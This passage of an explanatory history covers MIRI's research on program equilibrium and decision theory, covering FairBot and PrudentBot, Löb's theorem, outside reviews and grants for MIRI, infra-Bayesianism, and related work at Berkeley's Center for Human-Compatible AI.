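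The same argument does not work for defection because Step 1 has no counterpart. A FairBot defects when it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates. A proof that the opponent defects would rule out a proof that it cooperates only if the axioms are consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3. A player who switched to another program could get 4 only if that program defected while FairBot cooperated, and FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

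LaVictoire and colleagues acknowledge that their idealized programs are computationally intractable, since they can search for proofs of any length. A real program would have to stop searching at some point. The paper relies on the existence of versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* later worked out such a version in detail.

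### The improvement on FairBot

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when it could have earned 4 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it, but it cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots.

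The additional check needs slightly stronger axioms, namely Peano Arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because no proof of that program's cooperation exists, and without the extra assumption PrudentBot could not be sure of this. The payoffs compare as follows:

| Your program | Against a reworded copy of itself | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
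|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's exact-text program | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 4 | 1 |

LaVictoire and colleagues argue against the intuition, which some readers may have, that it is virtuous to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. In their deliberately silly example, you have a cold and would rather stay home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in the hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so formally you are playing a prisoner's dilemma against an unconditional cooperator. Hardly anyone would feel obliged to repay the virus by going out and spreading it. LaVictoire and colleagues conclude that it is too tempting to think of simple programs as people.

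PrudentBot is not the best possible program in any general sense. Barasz and colleagues tried several natural definitions of an optimal modal agent and ran into a different obstacle each time. LaVictoire modestly described these contests as a toy universe for studying decision theory, and as a philosophical hint that good communication can make cooperation possible without the usual costs of enforcement.

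Academic researchers took up the result. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld built on it and thanked Stiennon for comments. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper about AI systems that learn to play against one another, treats FairBot as a standard example and uses Löb's theorem to derive cooperation between two FairBots. The paper comes from researchers with no evident connection to the 2013 workshop.

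### What the participants did next

Easwaran's *Synthese* paper classifying Newcomb problems is the clearest case of a workshop leading to academic work on decision theory. By his own account, the paper began at the September 2013 workshop, when he was at the University of Southern California. He also sorts decision theories by where in the chain of causes they place an intervention, for example on the act itself or on something earlier that produces it. He suggests that several of these points may matter to rationality at once, which is not MIRI's position.

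Preston Greene, a philosopher listed at NTU, attended in June 2015 and later published on functional decision theory. He had already questioned the special role that standard decision theory gives to the moment of choice in his Rutgers doctoral dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013). After the workshop, he began including MIRI's theory among the options he discussed.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares evaluating decision theories to running a drug trial. A researcher who wants to know what makes people rich in Newcomb's problem has to decide what to vary. If she varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If she varies the theory people follow and lets the predictor respond, those whose theory recommends taking one box tend to get the $1 million. Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about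 which experiment to run.

Greene then examines earlier theories that try to do well in the second experiment. The most developed, by Christopher Meacham, tells agents to follow the plan they would have chosen before they had any evidence. An agent without evidence would need to know whether the prediction has already happened, and Greene doubts there is a sensible way to assign a probability to this. He suggests that functional decision theory might solve the problem because it does not depend on time. He thanks Soares and Levinstein for comments, so he was certainly in contact with MIRI's researchers, but he does not mention the workshop, and any part it played in that contact is a guess.

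Jan Leike attended the Oxford workshop in November 2013 while at the University of Freiburg, and the June 2015 workshop while at the Australian National University. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, also from June 2015, Everitt, Leike and Hutter examined how the two standard theories apply to an agent that makes a series of choices. They write that the project, partly funded by an Australian research grant, started at a MIRIxCanberra workshop sponsored by MIRI.

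In "Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory", Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter found that CDT extends to a series of choices in only one natural way but EDT in two, because an evidential agent can treat either its next act or its whole plan as evidence. Their example involves a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. For a fee, a doctor can test for the parasite and remove it. Later the agent may meet a kitten, and petting it would be a sign of infection. An agent that treats its whole plan as evidence notices at the outset that it would not pet the kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that considers only its next act sees the doctor but still doesn't pet the kitten, while an agent that follows CDT sees the doctor and pets it.

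Everitt and colleagues judged that neither theory was the final answer, since CDT does badly in Newcomb's problem and EDT in the kitten problem. They cited timeless and updateless decision theory as attempts to do better, but noted that neither yet had an explicit formal definition.

Leike's next project with MIRI's researchers dealt with agents that predict one another. Game theorists had shown in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game will approach a Nash equilibrium if each starts by giving some probability to the strategies the others actually follow, a condition known as a grain of truth. The condition is hard to satisfy because a player who reasons about the others' strategies often ends up with a strategy the others had not considered. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, it holds if everyone considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed date or until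 the opponent defects, and defect from then on. It fails once players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructed a large class of strategies that satisfies the grain of truth condition. It used the reflective oracle, a device invented by MIRI's researchers that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output. The program may itself consult the oracle, so it could ask which of two outputs it is more likely to give and then give the other. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering at random in such cases, so that both outputs are equally likely and neither answer is wrong.

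Leike was at the Australian National University and the other two were at MIRI. The result also went into Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, acknowledged that the 2016 paper had not quite stated or proved a solution to the original problem, and supplied one. By then Leike worked at Anthropic and had long been known for research on training AI systems from human feedback. Decision theory was no longer his main subject, though he had not left it completely.

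Victoria Krakovna was at Harvard when she attended the decision theory workshop in June 2015, and she returned in August 2016 for one on machine learning. She later joined Google DeepMind, where she worked on preventing AI systems from causing unwanted side effects. The 2016 workshop covered side effects, so it may have been more relevant to her career than the 2015 one, but nothing shows that either workshop determined her choice of subject.

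Christiano also moved away from this work, though he had devised the best program in the 2014 paper. By November 2017 he was at OpenAI, and MIRI held a weekend workshop to look for common ground between his research and its own.

MIRI hired many of the people who returned. At least nine participants appear first with another affiliation and later as MIRI members. Seven came from universities: Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Taylor, Andrew Critch, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Soares came from Google and Sam Eisenstat from Twitter. Eisenstat had started with a local group, and his *MIRIxUW workshop report* (2015) describes four people spending a Saturday in February on three papers about logic and probability. Three months later he attended MIRI's first introductory workshop.

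The workshops served as a long job interview for these nine, and drew people out of academia at least as much as they brought ideas into it. Some ideas did move into academia. In the fall of 2015, Benson-Tilsen and Critch ran a weekly seminar at UC Berkeley, which MIRI's *PDTAI* (2015) describes as covering agents that can model themselves and one another precisely.

### What a week together produced

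The April 2013 workshop succeeded under favorable conditions. LaVictoire arrived with a draft that had a known defect, some participants could prove theorems and others could write software to test them, and they had at least nine days. Slepnev, LaVictoire and Stiennon had made progress over more than a year of exchanging ideas through posts and occasional visits, but the general class of programs, the software and PrudentBot all came within a few weeks once a dozen people were in one place. The three might have reached the same results later without meeting, but the workshop clearly saved time.

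Other workshops produced less. In July 2013 the participants examined a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that comes to assign high probability to every true law of the form "all numbers have this property". Their main result was a proof that this method can give a probability of zero to true statements of a more complicated kind, which Demski discussed briefly in a blog post. In September the participants collected open problems, made some progress on formalizing updateless decision theory, and invented a puzzle called the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. On a page that runs to July 2018, MIRI still describes results from the April, July and September 2013 workshops as being written up. Only the April entry names a finished paper, "Robust Cooperation", though MIRI may have neglected to update the entries.

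In *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, Fallenstein admitted that earlier results had taken quite a while to appear even as drafts. Participants in the December 2013 workshop therefore set aside time during the workshop and in the days after it to produce seven short write-ups. These came out within about a week, but they were rough notes for people who already knew the background.

Projects that began at the introductory workshops on decision theory in June and August 2015 became forum posts, such as one about fixed-point theorems. Posts suited MIRI's staff and the visitors from technology companies, who did not need publications, but they were much less useful to doctoral students. Three days was also too short for most visitors to start a paper of their own. Authors have traced only two academic papers on Newcomb-like problems to a MIRI event. Easwaran's came from the week-long workshop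 of September 2013, and the one by Everitt and colleagues came from the local meeting in Canberra, where they could go on working together at their own university.

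## Grants to MIRI and its associates, and how experts judged the work

Most of the academics who came to MIRI's workshops already found its questions interesting. In 2015 and 2016, two funders asked outside computer scientists to assess MIRI's plans and papers, and one of the funders published many of the assessments.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 program

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute invited proposals and funded 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. Its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, puts the awards at about $7 million, while its later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Most of this was Musk's money. Open Philanthropy, a large effective-altruist grantmaker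 since renamed Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 because the strongest proposals cost more than the $6 million available.

MIRI's Benya Fallenstein won $250,000. In the proposal, Fallenstein compared the work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 wrote down a toy model of a multistage rocket and the equation for its motion under ideal conditions, long before anyone could build one. Fallenstein planned similar toy models and formal theory for powerful AI systems. One aim was an agent with no incentive to resist when its programmers correct its goals. Another was a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Fallenstein also hoped to overcome obstacles to cooperation between agents, the part of the plan closest to program equilibrium, but did not commit to a particular theorem or article. The 2016 paper on the grain of truth problem, which Fallenstein wrote with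 Leike and Taylor, fits the plan, but that doesn't show that this grant paid for it.

The institute called this the first peer-reviewed grants program on AI safety. AI experts read the first-round proposals, and a panel chose among the finalists in June. Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the panel meeting, thought the panel had favored neither mainstream academics nor people already in AI safety. The winners included Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, and Stuart Russell. Academics wary of the subject could now apply for money through a familiar process and see respected colleagues among the winners.

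Universities could take no more than 15% for overheads, and the institute told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and Open Philanthropy thought these budget limits might be part of the reason.

A panel chose MIRI's plan for the award over many academic ones, but it was judging proposed work rather than results. The other winners did not necessarily share MIRI's interests. Vincent Conitzer, who later founded a lab on cooperation between AI systems, received his grant to build a system that makes moral judgments. Ramana Kumar's interests were closer to MIRI's. He proposed to write software that could reason about its own modifications, using partial solutions that until then existed only on paper.

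### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI

Open Philanthropy looked at results a year later, when it considered funding MIRI directly. MIRI was spending about $2 million a year at the time, and a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let it hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead and published its reasons at length.

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favor work by newer staff, both to learn what an additional hire would contribute and to avoid older work that might involve Paul Christiano, who was now one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic. Two of the four advisers reviewed each of the first four papers.

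Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, all anonymous, chosen for their expertise in the relevant areas. Three of the papers had two outside reviewers each. The fourth had only one, because few people had the right background. MIRI asked to keep the fifth result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the process ended with a day-long meeting.

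Four of the five results dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to check, and none dealt with Newcomb-like problems. One outside reviewer gave the example of a digit of π so far along that nobody can compute it. It seems right to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, but standard probability theory gives the true digit a probability of 1 and the others 0, because the definition of π already determines it.

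MIRI saw work on logical uncertainty as groundwork for decision theory. A program playing a prisoner's dilemma against its copy has to consider both cooperating and defecting, although it can output only one. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, argues that the program therefore needs a way to assign probabilities to both. Schwarz also criticized functional decision theory for lacking such a method. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought that a theory of what-if reasoning would help with logical uncertainty, but not the reverse.

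### What the reviewers concluded

Before the reviews began, Soares estimated how likely outside reviewers were to call each paper "good". The table sets his estimates beside the results.

| Result | Subject | Soares's estimate | Outside reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Software that checks proofs about software like itself | 10% | Strong praise from one reviewer |
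| *Inductive Coherence* | Probabilities that respect logical relations between claims | 20% | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Learning patterns when answers arrive ever later | 8% | Two harsh reviews |
| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy) | Good guesses about hard computations | 25% | Very mixed |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Probabilities that respect both logic and patterns | None | None |

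Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the full reviews of the three finished papers. The HOL paper, by Fallenstein and Kumar, deals with the Löbian obstacle in programs that replace themselves with new versions. It gets around the obstacle, but each additional layer of checking requires a slightly stronger assumption about which infinite sets exist. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. The reviewer called the results an important milestone but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on real self-updating software.

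Open Philanthropy's own advisers were less interested in the paper. One considered it about as promising as other AI safety research. The other found it technically impressive but less promising than typical safety research, expecting AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb rather than proofs.

The reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* questioned its usefulness. Its algorithm takes an enormous amount of time, and anyone who stops it early has no assurance that its probabilities are close to the final ones. One reviewer, who was enthusiastic about the general area, had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and thought the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He counted an extremely slow algorithm as progress because the existing ideal theories of learning can't run on any computer.

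*Asymptotic Convergence* received the worst reviews. One reviewer found gaps in the proof of its main theorem and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks. The other thought a competent graduate student could do so in a day or two. MIRI posted clarifications of the proof, and Soares agreed with nearly all of the second review. But he objected when the first reviewer asked why a standard method, which weights each forecaster by its past record, would not work just as well. The paper contains an example designed to make that method fail, in which the forecaster that happened to guess a coin toss correctly gets far too much weight.

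Soares said neither paper was compelling on its own. MIRI cared about the pair because the simplest way to respect logical relations clashed with the simplest way to learn patterns. Logical induction does both. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where programs bet on mathematical claims, and sets the prices so that no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

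Open Philanthropy summarized the reviewed work as nontrivial but unimpressive, with the HOL paper a notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also tentatively thought the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. Its advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning underlies all the leading AI systems, so this objection has become more serious.

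The sample also represented MIRI's work on decision theory and games poorly. Soares thought the grain of truth paper would impress reviewers more, and put its chance of a "good" verdict at 40% or more, but Open Philanthropy did not include it.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid, and what it gave later

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding research it doubted. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess its research. Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and hoped its newer machine learning agenda would go better. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

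It also had reservations about MIRI's conduct. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of AI risk or afraid of being associated with MIRI, and it worried about MIRI's limited contact with academia.

Its staff thought one could argue for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose $500,000, similar to what they expected to give strong academic researchers, and said there was a strong chance they would renew the grant after a year. But within two or three years, they would want a clearer case for the research or some other new benefit.

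| Award | Amount | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Uncertainty about the negative assessment; MIRI's past influence; more researchers in the field |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | A very positive review of logical induction; less risk of appearing to single out MIRI |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | A committee set the sum from its members' combined judgments |
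| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | Much the same pros and cons as before; the committee again set the sum |

The 2017 increase came sooner than planned and depended heavily on one reviewer's opinion. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* describes the reviewer as a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Its advisers remained skeptical on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

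The 2017 grant covered about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI wrote in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that it had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the previous one would together raise the share to roughly 60% of its expected budget, or $4.38 million a year. It also announced $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grant fund.

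Open Philanthropy's four awards total about $14.6 million. Only the first two, which make up less than a third of that total, came with published expert opinions on the research. The later, larger awards show that the committee valued MIRI, but they are not evidence that more computer scientists had come to admire its work.

### The dispute over academic endorsement

In an online exchange in October 2016, a critic told Soares that the review was more damaging than MIRI admitted. The critic saw little evidence of academic endorsement, collaboration or industry interest for an organization that spent $2 million a year. The critic also said that timeless and updateless decision theory, which MIRI had promoted heavily, had become obscure. In the critic's view, MIRI had received about as sympathetic a hearing as it could hope for, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before. The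 critic argued that if Dewey remained unconvinced after 100 hours, the simplest explanation was that the research was not very good.

Soares replied that outsiders lacked context. He said MIRI had been thinking about these problems for more than a decade and deliberately chose topics that academia and industry would neglect. He took some of the blame for explaining the agenda poorly to Dewey and noticing too late how much they misunderstood each other. He said he would have picked different papers to demonstrate technical skill, including the grain of truth paper and Andrew Critch's paper on Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. On decision theory, he pointed to the interest from professionals at the 2015 Cambridge conference. Another academic, from outside the field, had heard similar reports and thought that respect for MIRI was growing.

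MIRI had predicted lukewarm reviews, so its explanation for them was not just an excuse made up afterwards. But it had also said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. Yudkowsky's reason, given before the reviews, was that the ideas that eventually matter for safety will probably be so simple that a reviewer thinks "Oh I could have thought of that." He may be right, but then a bad review is very weak evidence against MIRI, and a funder needs some other way to tell good research from bad.

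The critic had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be no more favorable. Shulman won the bet with the 2017 grant, and the winnings went to MIRI at his request. The grant showed that one eminent researcher could come to admire the work, but not how many others would.

Later publications partly support each side. *Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, so the critic had dismissed the decision theory too early. The grain of truth paper appeared at an established AI conference in 2016, though its main claim later needed correcting. A short version of logical induction appeared in 2017 at TARK, an academic conference on rationality and knowledge. Publication in these respectable venues is better evidence than conversations at Cambridge, but the list is short for an institute with MIRI's budget. The paper in the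 most prestigious journal also impressed philosophers rather than the computer scientists whose opinion Open Philanthropy had sought.

MIRI has since largely left this research. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical work. Its agent foundations team left that June to continue independently. In late 2025 MIRI began its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. By the start of 2026 it was mainly advocating a halt to the development of superhuman AI.

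### Vanessa Kosoy's route into learning theory

Kosoy, whose draft had received the mixed reviews, developed a research program largely outside MIRI's staff. She had attended a MIRI workshop in 2015 and later wrote dozens of posts for the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. She aimed to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and their alignment, based on learning theory, the study of what an algorithm can learn from data and how fast.

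In November 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund gave her $100,000 for this work. Fund manager Oliver Habryka explains in the fund's *November 2020* (2020) that he did not fully understand her agenda and relied mainly on references. These were strongly positive, and he was more excited about this grant than any other he made in that round. But the references came from MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a few independent researchers, so they did not meet critics' demand for endorsement from outside the AI safety community.

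Kosoy developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism on the forum with Alexander Appel. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a single probability to each event, but an infra-Bayesian agent can use a range, such as a 30% to 50% chance of rain. It then chooses the plan with the best guaranteed result over that range. This is useful when the world is too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe exactly, such as when it contains copies or predictors of the agent. Kosoy and Appel also applied the theory to Newcomb-like problems.

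Two grants from the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund supported other people's work on the theory. Lukas Holter Melgaard received £9,600 in June 2022 to spend three months summarizing it. Paul Rapoport received $9,000 in October 2023 for independent research, which led to a write-up on how infra-Bayesian agents behave in games played by a whole population.

The academic result was *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which Appel and Kosoy published in 2025 at the Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue in the field. The paper studies a learner that makes a long series of decisions. Each of the learner's hypotheses gives a range of possible probabilities for the outcome of a decision, and an adversary who has seen everything so far may choose any probabilities in that range. Regret is how far the learner falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the right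 hypothesis from the start. Appel and Kosoy proved upper and lower bounds on regret. The bounds don't meet, but they are close enough to determine exactly when a learner can keep its total regret growing no faster than the number of decisions raised to a fixed power below one. The paper also improves the best known bounds in two standard settings, but does not show that an efficient algorithm could achieve them.

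Referees in learning theory had thus accepted work that grew out of the forum, something the references behind the 2020 grant could not establish. But the referees did not have to accept its decision theory, because the theorems hold whatever one thinks of Newcomb's problem.

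## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

In 2016, Open Philanthropy granted $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell. CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) announced the grant on August 29. The grant was eleven times the $500,000 that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI that year, when it also published its doubts about MIRI. The founding plans did not mention decision theory, but within a few years the center's publications included work on some of MIRI's questions.

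### What the funder expected

Russell co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most widely used textbooks in the field. Open Philanthropy knew of no other mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI. It also thought he communicated well and had a good reputation among AI researchers, many of whom MIRI had put off.

CHAI's research starts from an objection to the usual way of building AI systems, in which the designers choose an objective and assume it is right. Its researchers expect any first attempt to write human values as a formula to be wrong in important ways, so they want systems that remain uncertain about their objectives and defer to people. A robot that is unsure whether its owner would approve of its plan has a reason to let the owner switch it off, because the owner may know better.

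The founding grant listed topics that fit this program. One was inverse reinforcement learning, or using people's behavior to infer what they want. Others were objectives that contain vague terms such as "health", the effect of human inconsistency on values, and conceptual questions such as how to make tradeoffs among people. The grant did not list Newcomb-like problems, program equilibrium or the choice between CDT and EDT.

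Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to build the field of AI safety. It expected a center to make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps choose it as a career, and to give those already in the field more time for it. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would make safety a normal part of AI research. Its study of earlier philanthropy, still in progress, suggested that new academic centers were very common in successful efforts to build fields. Because that impression came from the successes, it is weak evidence of how often such centers fail.

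The funder also forecast a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The grant provided only about $1.1 million a year, so CHAI needed other money to reach $2 million. Russell had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he had already committed most of it or soon would. He thought a fully funded center could eventually spend about $7 million a year.

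In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a larger five-year grant. The total, which it updated in April 2024, is $11,955,246, or about $2.4 million a year. The renewal notice does not mention the forecast, but Open Philanthropy was presumably satisfied, since it more than doubled its annual support.

CHAI also received support indirectly through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that Andrew Critch founded in 2017 after working at MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $705,000 over two years for its work with CHAI, including a year's funding for machine learning researchers employed by BERI. Open Philanthropy had made earlier grants for this collaboration in July 2017 and January 2019. Its two main grants to CHAI itself total $17.5 million, more than the $14.6 million it gave MIRI.

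### How decision theory came in

CHAI would have had some research close to MIRI's interests even if nobody had come from MIRI, because one of its founding researchers, Joseph Halpern of Cornell, already worked on related problems. Halpern had spoken at the 2015 Cambridge conference and was among the seven professors named in the grant alongside Russell. In 2018 he published a paper on ratifiable acts, which are acts that an agent still considers at least as good as the alternatives after deciding on them. Neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable in the Damascus problem, because deciding on either city is evidence that Death is waiting there. Halpern and Rafael Pass also studied games with "translucent" players, who take into account that others may partly see what they are about to do.

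Critch already had a Berkeley doctorate when he attended MIRI's workshop in July 2013, and MIRI later hired him. MIRI's attendance lists show him on its staff in November 2016 and at UC Berkeley a year later. At CHAI, he and Russell studied AI systems that serve several people at once. They found that if those people disagree about the facts, a Pareto-efficient system must gradually give more weight to those whose beliefs turn out to be accurate.

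Michael Dennis attended a MIRI weekend workshop on agent foundations in March 2017, meant for technical researchers who had not worked much with the institute. MIRI already listed him at UC Berkeley, but the workshop may have introduced him to the questions he later wrote about with Critch. Most of his doctoral work was on other subjects. He helped develop a way to generate training environments for AI systems automatically, and contributed to a project that found simple tricks for beating superhuman Go programs. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists him among the year's graduates and gives DeepMind as his next employer.

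Johannes Treutlein came to Berkeley for a doctorate after an earlier scholarship from the Center on Long-Term Risk. He had already written with Dennis and Caspar Oesterheld in 2021 about coordination between AI systems that have not trained together. His 2023 paper on "evidential cooperation in large worlds" models the EDT-based idea that agents too far apart to affect one another may still have reason to cooperate if they make decisions in similar ways. The same year, he, Oesterheld and two colleagues published a conference paper on forecasts that influence the events they predict, and on how to reward forecasters for honesty in such cases. Treutlein had these interests before he joined CHAI, which gave him a place to pursue them.

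The same progress report lists an invited talk by Nisan Stiennon called "Metagames and Imprecise Probability". Stiennon had posted on LessWrong in 2012 an early proof of cooperation between programs.

### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

Critch proved his best-known result in this area at MIRI in early 2016, before CHAI existed. *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version of the paper in 2019, and CHAI lists it among its publications. In the original, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch writes that Paul Christiano's belief that such a result should exist strongly influenced his decision to look for one. He also thanks Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor and Sam Eisenstat for conversations, and reports support from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants program.

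Suppose FairBot has a limited search, as any real program would. It checks every proof of up to *k* characters and defects if none shows that the opponent will cooperate. It seems that two such programs would both run out of proofs to check and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do. All of them either answered wrongly at first or gave an invalid argument for the right answer, and he had made the same mistake himself.

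The ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not settle the matter, because the proof of cooperation might be longer than *k* characters. Critch's version keeps track of length. Let P(*k*) be a statement about the limit *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate", and let □ₖP(*k*) mean "P(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters". In a reasonably efficient proof system, the theorem implies the following:

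- If the axioms prove that □ₖP(*k*) → P(*k*) for every *k*, they also prove P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

FairBots meet the condition because, if there is a proof of at most *k* characters that they cooperate, each one finds it and cooperates. Two FairBots with a large enough limit therefore cooperate.

The proof fits within the limit because a single argument of fixed length covers every large *k*. Applying it to a particular limit only requires writing that number into the argument, which adds roughly one character per digit. Raising the limit from a million characters to a trillion gives the programs a million times more room but adds only six digits to the number, so the proof always fits once the limit is large enough.

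As with the original FairBots, the two programs can be written differently, and they can also have different search limits. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, searching up to a limit that increases with the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other if their limits are large enough.

If the programs try every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, the time they need grows exponentially with the length of the proof, an objection Oesterheld raised in 2019. Critch, Dennis and Russell later replied that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. Programs that tried the known proof first would finish in a tiny fraction of a second. But the exact proof depends on how each program is written, so designers would have to agree on some standards or accept a slower search.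 In 2022 the three still listed a working version on an ordinary computer as an open problem, though they expected it to be possible. They also did not know whether PrudentBot, the 2014 paper's improvement on FairBot, had a version with limited proofs.

Other logicians have noticed Critch's result. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes it as one solution to the Löbian obstacle and proposes different logics that avoid the obstacle. The paper leaves open whether agents that reason in those logics would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

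In a short section on CDT, Critch's original paper also describes two FairBots that run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither printed answer can affect the other, so by causal reasoning each program would do better to print "defect". But a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so the outcome in which one gains by defecting is logically impossible. Critch compares this to Newcomb's problem and concludes that agents with readable code require a new account of what makes a decision optimal.

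Causal decision theorists have a fairly good reply. Choosing which program to submit affects the opponent, because the opponent reads the program before moving, so causal decision theory can recommend submitting FairBot. The two sides disagree only about what the program should do once it is running, and the theorem holds whichever side is right.

### Two institutions that read each other's rules

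The later paper, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), applies these results to organizations. A company can read another company's bylaws much as a program reads source code. Critch, Dennis and Russell ask which internal rules lead to cooperation when each side can see the other's. All three gave CHAI as their affiliation.

They compare a lenient program with a strict one. The lenient program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The strict program defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so it is essentially FairBot. The lenient program seems nicer, since it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. One would expect two lenient programs to cooperate with each other and two strict ones to defect.

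The lenient program and its copy defect against each other when they can search through long enough proofs. Let P be the statement "the lenient program defects against its copy". If P has a short enough proof, the program finds it and defects, so P is true. This is the condition in Critch's theorem, so P does have such a proof, and both programs find it and defect. FairBots avoid this because they defect only when their search fails.

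The table includes two more rules from the paper, in which a program reasons about what its own cooperation would imply. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

| Rule that both programs follow | Result with long searches | Each player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate unless I can prove you will defect | Both defect | 1 |
| Defect unless I can prove you will cooperate | Both cooperate | 3 |
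| Cooperate only if I can prove that my cooperating implies yours | Both cooperate | 3 |
| Defect only if I can prove that my cooperating implies your defecting | Both defect | 1 |

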